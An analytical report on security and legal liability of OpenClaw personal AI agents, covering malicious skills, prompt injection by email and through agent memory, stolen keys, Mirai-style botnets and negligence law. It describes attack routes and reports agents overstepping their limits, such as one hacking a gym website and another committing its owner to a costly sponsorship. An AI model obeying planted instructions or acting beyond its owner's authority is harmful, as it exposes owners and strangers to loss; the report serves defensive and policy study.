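OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. The panel now prompts the owner to confirm a new gateway address. CyberInsider advised owners to replace any token that might have leaked, since a thief could keep using it even after the update.

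There is no sign of widespread attacks through this flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), in a copy from May, puts the likelihood of exploitation below 1 per cent and shows that the flaw was not on the list of flaws known to have been exploited. But such lists depend on someone noticing and reporting an attack, which the owner of a neglected home agent may not do.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an agent on the owner's computer during ordinary browsing. Zheng and colleagues describe a real attack in which someone stole the publishing credentials of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library, and released a version that installed remote-control software. The attack affected computers running OpenClaw, but it targeted everyone who used the library.

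### Malicious skills

Installing a skill gives its author much of the agent's power. A user approves the skill once, and it can then read files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". They cite a December 2025 demonstration by the security team Cato CTRL, in which a skill for making GIF images could install ransomware.

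Criminals exploited the same weakness within weeks on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. *ASTELD* attributes this to the registry's minimal checks, which let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, The Hacker News reported. Of these, 335 belonged to a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills posed as useful add-ons, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and directed users to install a supposed prerequisite that was a password stealer for Macs.

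*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes 703 found in public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 86.3 per cent used a fake prerequisite to get in. Most were ordinary malware delivered in a new way, and depended on a person or agent following installation instructions.

The widely repeated figure that 26 per cent of skills contain a vulnerability comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, though Wang and colleagues credit it to Cisco. Its researchers collected skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces other than ClawHub and used software to look for 14 patterns. They counted deliberate theft, careless code and broad permissions as vulnerabilities, and estimated that the true share was between 23 and 30 per cent. About 5.2 per cent of the skills had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malicious intent, though legitimate security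 tools can contain the same patterns.

Some of the same researchers then looked for skills that actually did harm (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). In January they collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces, ran 4,287 suspicious ones on isolated machines stocked with fake keys, and reviewed by hand any that misbehaved. They confirmed 157 as malicious, over half of them from one author. Each run lasted at most a minute, so the tests could have missed skills that waited longer before acting.

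Two later counts included ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries with software and checked the flagged skills by hand. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reported the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review.

| Source | Where and when | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | Two marketplaces, December 2025 | Skills with any vulnerability, including careless code | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) |
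| Liu and colleagues, behaviour study | The same two, January 2026 | Skills that behaved maliciously when run | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koi Security, reported by The Hacker News | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Skills that an audit found malicious | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, published March 2026 | Skills flagged by software and confirmed by hand | 400 of 150,108 (0.27%) |
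| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Skills that the registry's automated review rated malicious | 206 of 67,453 (0.31%) |

The 12 per cent figure dates from when ClawHub was small and one large campaign was under way. By the end of May, the registry was more than 20 times larger and had removed or marked the early malicious skills, so the lower share of malicious skills doesn't mean that criminals had lost interest. But a person choosing a skill at random from a large registry would probably have had well under a 1 per cent chance of getting a confirmed malicious one. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attackers tried to raise that chance by copying the names of popular skills and inflating download counts and ratings, which were the only signs of quality most users had.

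Totals for ClawHavoc vary widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives at least 1,184 skills from twelve accounts by 5 February, while *ASTELD* also cites a scan that found 824. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 in an old copy of ClawHub, because its researchers didn't have time to check by hand everything their software had flagged. They also counted republished copies separately. None of these totals measures how many owners installed a malicious skill, and neither do the inflated download counts.

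### Instructions hidden in messages and web pages

Prompt injection only requires a way to get text in front of the agent, not a software flaw or a stolen password. If the model obeys that text, the attacker can use whatever permissions the agent has. Connecting an inbox or allowing web browsing gives attackers a way to do this, and letting the agent run commands without approval makes an attack more dangerous.

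In the largest public test of a personal agent, described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited anyone to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, posing as administrators or inventing emergencies, and none got the secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of rules against revealing secrets or acting on emailed commands.

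If every email had been an equally good, independent attempt, zero successes in 6,000 would suggest a success rate of at most about 1 in 2,000. An attacker who sent one such email to each of 100,000 agents might still take over as many as 50. The real rate could be higher or lower. Irarrázaval had told the agent not to reply, so attackers couldn't learn from its answers. The agent also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise. Obvious attacks made it more suspicious of later emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. He expects weaker models to do worse, as they did in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

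An injection may also take effect later, through the agent's memory. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) summarises a demonstration by the company IronCore Labs, in which an OpenClaw agent recognised and blocked malicious instructions but copied parts of them into its daily notes. In later sessions the notes were part of the agent's trusted context, so the copied instructions could influence its actions. The summary is machine-written and doesn't give a success rate.

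Zheng and colleagues cite two academic tests of attacks on agents. In one, on a live OpenClaw agent, corrupting the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge raised the success rate of attacks from 24.6 per cent to between 64 and 74 per cent. In the other, attacks that planted lasting instructions in the agent's workspace succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time, even against models that resisted single malicious messages well. A low success rate for attacks made through a single email is therefore only partly reassuring if the agent keeps notes.

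### Stolen keys and personality files

An agent needs keys to its model account, chat apps and other services, and OpenClaw keeps many of them in files on the agent owner's computer. Malware that copies those files may let a thief use the accounts without controlling the agent.

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing malware, reported one such theft in February. The malware took the victim's main configuration file, gateway token and private device key, and the agent's personality and memory files. The token could let a thief connect to the agent if its port was open to the internet, and the device key could let them pose as the victim's device. The memory files probably contained notes on the victim's messages and appointments.

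The malware searched for certain file types and folder names and had no component designed for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018. Hudson Rock expects thieves to build tools for agent files, but this case shows only that an ordinary infection now exposes more than it used to.

### Tests and real attacks

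| Route | What researchers have demonstrated | What is known to have happened to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Open control panel | Cruz's installation accepted a one-letter token | Hundreds of panels leaked configuration files |
| Software flaw | One click on a link gave control of the computer | No listing of CVE-2026-25253 as exploited by May |
| Malicious skill | A GIF-making skill could install ransomware | Criminals published hundreds of skills, with an unknown number of victims |
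| Prompt injection | Blocked instructions survived in an agent's memory | Apparently no well-documented theft from an identified owner |
| Theft of keys | (No demonstration needed) | One infected computer, examined by Hudson Rock |

Some attacks probably go unrecorded, so the right-hand column is a minimum. An owner whose cryptocurrency disappears may never learn whether a skill, an email or an old virus was responsible, while researchers have good reason to publish a successful demonstration.

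### How a hijacked agent differs from a hijacked computer

An attacker who takes over a personal agent can ask it to search the owner's inbox, because the owner has already signed it in. Someone who breaks into an ordinary computer still has to find the passwords and work out which accounts matter. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* distinguishes threats to an agent from threats through it. In the second kind, the attacker uses the agent against other people, such as the owner's colleagues, who trust messages from the owner's address.

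The agent's actions also look like its owner's because they come from the usual machine and accounts. Owners also expect an agent to send email or run commands at three in the morning. Zheng and colleagues note that an attack may look like normal operation in the logs.

Instructions planted by a malicious skill can remain after the owner deletes it. *MalSkillBench* describes two skills that redefined what the agent was, and deleting such a skill might not undo its changes. Some early skills also set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker after the owner had removed the skill, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. After an attack, an owner needs to check the memory files, personality file and scheduled jobs as well as replace the keys.

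Ordinary malware does whatever its code specifies, but a hijacked agent's model may refuse the attacker's instructions, and the agent stops working if its account runs out of credit. A hijacked agent would count as rogue if its owner couldn't readily stop it, though most owners could if they noticed the hijacking.

### How well the 2026 defences work

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub added two checks on skills. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus and reputation services, and ClawScan reviews each skill with a language model. In June, ClawHub also announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose scanner, SkillSpector, looks for risky instructions and permissions.

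*MalSkills* reported 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already claimed to run security checks. Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May that the checks had not blocked. Two installed password stealers, and one used an oversized file to evade the scanners. JFrog, a software company, had disclosed the skill with the oversized file in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

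The other two skills exploited agents without installing any malware. One posed as a financial adviser but instructed the agent to recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by updating a file online, much as Moltbook's owners could change its checklist. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that he could buy a new token before they did and profit from the apparent demand. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how much money either skill made.

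Koc and colleagues, who include staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 per cent of cases, and 81.9 per cent of flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a final verdict of malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them, but about three-quarters of the skills rated suspicious. The scanners' relative accuracy can't be judged from these figures, because a language model that had seen their results gave the final verdicts, and the researchers have not yet released labels checked by people.

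The review rated another 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38 per cent of the total. If owners see a warning on more than a third of skills, they may learn to click past it, as Claude Code users did with approval requests. Neither scanner nor review fully tests what an agent does when it runs a skill. Koc and colleagues also propose that publishers sign their skills, but ClawHub had not introduced signing when they wrote.

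These defences help owners who update their software, choose a strong model and read warnings. The fix for the one-click flaw doesn't protect an agent running a version older than 2026.1.29, and removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't clean the computers that already installed it. An attacker may therefore keep control of a neglected agent long after the developers have fixed the flaw or the registry has removed the skill.

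## What did insecure home devices do when nobody looked after them?

AI agents that run with little supervision are too new to have much of a track record, but household devices have been left unattended in a similar way for ten years. In 2016 a program called Mirai hijacked hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers, most of which their owners had installed and then forgotten. It joined them into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls. Researchers have since measured how owners responded, and governments have passed laws on how manufacturers must build such devices.

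### How Mirai spread

The Mirai botnet relied on factory passwords. Manufacturers gave every unit of a model the same login, and many owners never changed it. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracks the botnet over seven months and describes how one infected device led to the next.

1. The device contacted internet addresses more or less at random, looking for others that accepted logins over Telnet, an old system for typing commands to a distant machine.
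2. When one answered, it tried ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62. The passwords included 123456 and 888888.
3. If a login worked, it sent the address and login to the attacker's server.
4. A separate program then logged in, worked out what hardware the device had and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down any rival malware, and began searching for more devices while it waited for orders.

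If a device's login was on the list, each infected device that tried to break in had about a one in six chance of succeeding, and devices faced repeated attempts. When the botnet appeared on 1 August 2016, 834 devices were searching for others to infect within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, peaked at about 600,000 in late November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

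The researchers saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million internet addresses, about 90 times the peak number of infected devices, because home connections often change address. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, they counted how many devices were searching for others to infect at the start of each hour. Scans of exposed agents that add up addresses over weeks can overcount in the same way.

### What the botnet did

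Mirai's operators mainly carried out denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it stops working. On 21 September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average size of earlier attacks on the site. Most of the infected devices were so weak that they searched for new victims at under 250 bytes per second.

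On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. The attacker was probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation network, which used Dyn's servers. Over five months, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including game servers, a Liberian phone company and a Russian cooking blog.

Someone using the name Anna-senpai published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum on 30 September. By the end of February the researchers had found 33 separate groups of control servers, and operators had written 48 new lists of logins. Some operators also attacked each other's servers. The attacks on Dyn and Krebs came from different groups of servers. One new version exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers instead of guessing passwords. It caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom and pushed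 the botnet to its November peak.

### Kimwolf, a botnet of television boxes

Ten years later, the largest such botnets are bigger. By January 2026, a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Two-thirds were unofficial Android TV boxes, which sellers often advertise as a way to stream paid channels for free.

Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which sell the use of other people's home connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from a household. The proxy software often comes hidden in phone games and apps, or already installed on the boxes. Kimwolf's operators found that they could send commands through a proxy into the home network behind it. Many boxes there accepted these commands without a login because their makers had left a factory testing tool switched on.

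A home router normally stops strangers from reaching the devices behind it, but it didn't stop this attack. Similarly, keeping OpenClaw's control panel private didn't stop the one-click attack. A guest's phone with the wrong game installed could be enough to infect a household's television box.

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the four botnets' combined size at over three million devices and reports attacks of about 30 terabits per second, some 48 times the traffic that hit Krebs in 2016. The total is uncertain, as Akamai, an internet company that helped with the operation, estimated that Kimwolf and Aisuru, another of the four, had 1 to 4 million devices.

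### Why owners did nothing

An infected device usually went on working. A camera scanning for other devices to infect at 250 bytes per second would hardly affect a home connection, and an owner whose television box arrived infected had never seen it run uninfected. KrebsOnSecurity points out that few people could set up their network to see what each device was sending, and even someone who traced the traffic to a phone would have to find the app responsible.

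The devices also harmed strangers. About half of the devices in Mirai were in South America and Southeast Asia, and half of its targets were in the United States. Replacing an infected camera would cost its owner money and benefit a website on another continent.

There was also no easy way to tell owners that their devices were infected. Antonakakis and colleagues note that nothing on the internet shows who owns a camera and that its maker usually cannot contact the buyer. Internet providers do know their customers, and Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) report in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than 87 per cent of infected addresses belonged to consumer broadband networks.

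### Whether telling owners helps

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined one group, cutting off nearly all internet access and showing instructions whenever the customer opened a browser. It emailed the same instructions to the second group and told the third nothing for 14 days. The researchers also followed its business customers, who never received such notices and were not randomly assigned.

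| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, told nothing | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no detectable difference. Of the 16 emailed customers who agreed to an interview, eight remembered the message and six had read it. Quarantine helped, but the groups were so small that the true gain over not notifying customers could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points. Many of the quarantined customers misunderstood the problem, and about a third ran antivirus software on their computers, which does nothing for a camera. But about 40 per cent unplugged a device, which works even if the owner doesn't understand why.

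Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removed it. This partly explains the high cleanup rate among customers who heard nothing. Çetin and colleagues guess that business customers took longer to get rid of it because they switch their equipment off less often. But a device that still had the same password should have caught Mirai again quickly. When the researchers restarted seven infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six caught it again, with average times ranging from two to 47 minutes. Yet only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier showed signs of infection in the following five months. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

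How long an infection lasts is a poor guide to how long the device stays vulnerable, which hardly anyone has measured directly. Vulnerable devices have evidently remained available to infect. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, which used more than four years of data, still counts Mirai's variants among the dominant families of malware on home devices.

### Takedowns, repairs and laws

Authorities can seize the servers that command a botnet, but this leaves the devices as vulnerable as before. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracked the Kimwolf botnet, told KrebsOnSecurity that after one earlier takedown it grew back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA, the proxy company whose network Kimwolf had used, later fixed the security flaw. The Justice Department's March statement came out on the day of the operation, too early to show whether the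 effect would last. In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

Repairs seem to last longer when the network operator makes them. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely, and the European networks that had briefly been among Mirai's largest hosts dropped back within about two weeks. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 per cent between September 2016 and February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that the company probably took some action, but they don't know what it was.

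Quarantine works too, but providers have little reason to offer it. About half of the quarantined customers in the Dutch-led study phoned the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got an email. The provider pays for those calls, but quarantine mostly benefits other people's networks. Some quarantined customers who ran small businesses from home also lost income.

Three laws put the duty on manufacturers instead.

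| Law | Dates | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law, SB 327 | Applies from 1 January 2020 | Reasonable security features, such as a different password on each device or a new login that the user must set before first use |
| Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | Applies from 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and a stated minimum period of security updates |
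| The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act | In force from 10 December 2024. Reporting of exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings and security updates during a stated support period |

Nobody appears to have measured whether these laws have reduced infections. The laws would have blocked Mirai's original method on any new device whose maker complied, but they don't change the devices already in people's homes. Antonakakis and colleagues predicted that attackers would move from passwords to software flaws, as one version of Mirai already had, and Kimwolf didn't need to guess passwords.

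Enforcement is also hard when the maker is an obscure brand selling through a marketplace. Hundreds of thousands of the devices in the March 2026 operation were in the United States, six years after California's law took effect, though the figures don't show how many were in California or how old they were. The European law reaches further because it covers software as well as hardware. It largely exempts free software that people develop outside a business, so most of the law may not apply to OpenClaw itself, but it probably will apply to companies that sell products based on OpenClaw.

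### How far the comparison with agents holds

Owners can neglect both cameras and agents without noticing any harm. This is well documented for cameras, but the extent of neglect among agents is still a guess. A neglected agent may also be harder to clean. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but an OpenClaw agent reloads its memory and personality files after a restart, including anything an attacker has added. The 74 per cent of home customers who got rid of Mirai without being told about it are therefore too hopeful a precedent for agents. Business customers' equipment, which stayed infected about three times as long and was probably switched off less often, may be a closer match.

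Uniform defaults are a weakness of both home devices and personal agents. Each OpenClaw installation normally has its own access token, so a list of default passwords like Mirai's wouldn't open its control panel. But many agents have the same permissive defaults for running commands, use the same few models and download skills from the same registry.

The same expected number of rogue agents in a year, N × p, can come from separate failures or from one shared flaw. Suppose 300,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of going rogue in a year. If the failures are independent, about 30 agents go rogue each year, and nearly every year has between 19 and 41. If instead there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared flaw takes over all of them, the expected number is still 30, but almost every year has none and about one year in 10,000 has 300,000. Mirai was much closer to the second pattern,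 so a first year without rogue agents would be weak evidence that agents are safe.

A hijacked camera harms outsiders but does almost no harm to its owner. A hijacked agent may also read its owner's email or spend their money, which gives the owner a reason to pay attention. An owner who isolates the agent from their own accounts, as MJ Rathbun's owner did, loses that reason and is in much the same position as the owner of a camera.

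Agents also cost more to run than a forgotten camera, which needs only a little electricity. An agent that wakes every half hour calls a model 48 times a day, which would cost about 29 dollars a month at a hypothetical two cents a call. Some owners will notice the bill and others will let the credit run out, so many neglected agents should stop by themselves. An agent that uses a model on its owner's computer has no charge per call, so it could keep running.

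Most agents depend on a model provider that can cut them off, much as Deutsche Telekom could repair its own routers. The provider also has its customers' contact details. The results for email suggest that a provider should pause the account when it finds a hijacked agent and wait for the owner to respond, because a warning message may go unread. Agent owners may read their email more carefully than broadband customers did in 2018, but nobody has tested this.

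The largest difference between these devices and AI agents is who chooses the harm. Without orders, a Mirai device only looked for more devices to infect, and the attacks on websites began when an operator picked a target. An agent already has instructions and can find a target while following them, as the Rathbun agent apparently did with Shambaugh. The botnets are therefore good evidence of what attackers can do with neglected machines, but very weak evidence of how often an agent would go wrong without an attacker. The botnets also had control servers that police could seize. An agent following its own instructions may have none, so stopping it means finding its owner, its computer or its model account.

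## Who is legally responsible for harm done by a personal agent?

Nobody can sue software, so anyone harmed by a personal agent has to sue a person or company connected with it. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told Australia's ABC after the gym booking. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists those who could be liable in that case as the user, OpenClaw's developers, the company that supplied the model, and the gym. A claim against the owner would most likely be for negligence, which means arguing that the owner's carelessness caused the harm. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have reported a lawsuit against an individual over what their personal agent did, so lawyers have to reason from older rules.

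The cybersecurity PR agency Eskenzi PR asked the British public who should be responsible if an agent broke the law. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that 40 per cent chose the company that built the agent, 25 per cent chose the service the agent was using, and 18 per cent chose the agent's user. The article gives no sample size. It also quotes a lawyer, Jonathan Armstrong, who thinks that in most cases users will be responsible for the AI they use, sometimes even if its actions surprised them.

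### The four parts of negligence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by not taking ordinary care in managing their property. Courts in common-law countries usually divide a claim for such an injury into four parts, and the harmed person has to prove all of them.

1. Duty: the owner owed the harmed person reasonable care. This is easiest to show when an agent causes physical injury or damages property. Courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss, which is what most agents are likely to cause.
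2. Breach: the owner took less care than a reasonable person would have. Boyd's decision to give a news-summary agent access to his text messages might qualify.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened without the careless act, and it was a foreseeable kind of result. If the owner would have approved the harmful message anyway, the failure to ask for approval did not cause the harm.
4. Damage: the harmed person suffered a loss that the law compensates. Annoyance is usually not enough, so most people who received Boyd's unwanted texts would have no claim.

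### What a reasonable owner checks

In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an agent that posts in public has a one in 50 chance each year of doing $10,000 of harm to a stranger, an expected harm of $200 a year. Reading the agent's records for ten minutes a day would take about 61 hours a year, worth about $1,200 at $20 an hour. Approving only its public posts might take five minutes a week, worth about $87 a year.

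If each precaution alone would prevent nearly all the harm, Hand's test would require the owner to approve the posts but not to read all the records. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that a court might care more about the limits an owner sets than about how long the owner spends watching the agent.

Official advice can also help a court decide what is reasonable. In its notice on the gym case, ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review their actions, especially when other people's services are involved. A court can find an owner careless for ignoring such advice even if hardly anyone follows it.

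The owner's choice of model may also affect liability. American agency law makes a principal (the person an agent acts for) liable for carelessness in selecting, supervising or controlling the agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, an owner who chose a cheap model known to obey planted instructions might be liable for careless selection.

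### Unexpected acts and ignored warnings

Foreseeability is the hardest part to apply. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that a developer can't predict which error a model will make, and a user can't predict the steps an agent will choose. One answer in the legal literature is to ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between owner and developer.

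The outcome could depend on how specifically a court describes the event. Hardly anyone would have predicted that MJ Rathbun would research a volunteer and publish a long attack on him. But its owner could have predicted that an agent with a blog, orders not to ask, and an instruction in its personality file not to stand down might publish something unfair about someone. After the publicity of 2026, owners will find it harder to claim they didn't know agents could exceed their instructions.

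Ignoring the software's warnings is evidence of carelessness, but probably not a breach of duty in itself. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines, and that the project is meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. A warning makes it harder for an owner to plead ignorance. But the breach of duty would be failing to take a reasonable precaution, and a warning that no setup is perfectly secure doesn't identify one.

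OpenClaw's warning against switching off the device check is more specific. Ignoring it would matter if a stranger then got in through the control panel, but not if the agent caused the harm by itself, because that harm would be unrelated to the warning. An owner who kept the default settings could also argue that it was reasonable to trust them, although the same guidance recommends stricter ones.

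### The agent as a tool

Treating an agent as a tool requires the least change to the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this view of AI products generally, holding makers responsible for defects and users responsible for careless use. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), MacKenzie, a retired American judge, also thinks negligence law can handle agents that start actions without direct supervision. Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that tort law (the law of compensation for harm) needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul.

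The best objection to treating a personal agent as a tool is that a tool's user controls each step. Yao limits the tool category to cases like a calculator or a search engine, where a person gives an input and decides what to do with the result. The owner of a persistent agent may set a goal in February and learn in March how the agent pursued it. If the owner behaved reasonably, a harmed person who can't prove a defect gets no compensation.

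Self-driving cars offer another version of this model, in which a user without effective control is not at fault and responsibility moves to the manufacturer. The think tank interface uses this comparison to propose that courts and insurers classify agents by their autonomy. The comparison suits hosted agents better than OpenClaw, whose owners choose the model, permissions and instructions.

### The agent as an employee

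Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) prefers this doctrine to analogies with products or animals, and combines it with strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also argues that existing rules on agents and employers can attribute a program's conduct to the people behind it without treating the program as a person.

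An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that an AI system can't commit one unless it has a legal duty to violate. Courts could treat the system as if it had the duties a human would have in its place, but the institute warns that this could hide important differences between people and machines.

Courts also excuse employers from liability for harm an employee does on a "frolic", when he has abandoned the job for a purpose of his own. Yao likens an agent's drift from its owner's plan to a frolic. An owner who behaved reasonably might then escape liability for harm done by a rogue agent.

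Yao's example from Davos shows how hard it is to draw that line. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum. Arranging access was part of the agent's job, but while he slept it also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship, which went beyond the job. He said he couldn't pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

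When an agent misuses its owner's card, the owner may bear the loss. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the lawyer Douglas Wood says that the card issuer will argue that the owner authorised the agent, and that American federal law would offer no protection.

### The agent as an animal

The common law has traditionally made the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, but the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only for dangerous tendencies the owner knew about. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's "keeper". It also raises the best objection, which is that if agents misbehave at random, an owner whose agent has never done anything dangerous doesn't know of any dangerous tendency.

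That objection is weaker for agents than for dogs, because a model's failure is evidence about every agent that uses the model, while a bite is evidence about only one dog. Owners could therefore learn of a dangerous tendency from the news. But an agent's behaviour can change overnight if its provider updates the model.

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible person. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he compares an airline's chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner the victim can sue. In his comparison, a wolf is an agent that empties a crypto wallet and has no clear owner, and a stray dog is an abandoned agent. He calls the agent that attacked an open-source volunteer an ownerless fox. If he means the agent MJ Rathbun, the comparison doesn't quite fit, because its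 owner eventually came forward.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

People who transport hazardous waste or do similarly dangerous work can be liable for accidents even if they took every reasonable precaution. The usual argument for this rule, called strict liability, is that reasonable care can't remove the risk to other people. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if the same is true of them.

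Most supporters of strict liability would impose it on developers. A model bill published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. It would also void contracts that make others, including users, cover a developer's costs.

Strict liability is harder to justify for owners. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) notes that it assumes the owner can control the system, which AI owners sometimes can't. Many agents also do only low-risk work, such as summarising the news. Applying strict liability to every agent would make careful owners pay for rare accidents they couldn't prevent, while limiting it to dangerous agents would require a way to identify them in advance.

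### California's AB 316

The law firm Baker Botts notes that California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the law, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers individual owners as well as companies. An owner who rewrites an agent's personality file has arguably modified the agent as well as used it.

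A claimant still has to prove all four parts of negligence, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. An owner can't argue "the agent did it by itself", but can argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to. The two arguments may rest on much the same facts, so the law helps harmed people less than its wording suggests. In a letter of support to the governor, the University of San Diego (2025) described the measure as clarifying what even opponents agreed the law should be.

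### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

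The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as his service provider and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost C$650.88. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02.

The decision is good support for the idea that people can't avoid responsibility by blaming their software. It is weaker support for claims against individuals, because the duty came from the relationship between a company and its customer, and Shambaugh had no such relationship with MJ Rathbun's owner. As a small-claims decision, it also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

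### The European product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and counts software as a product. Its introductory text treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, including those that supply software over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May 2026.

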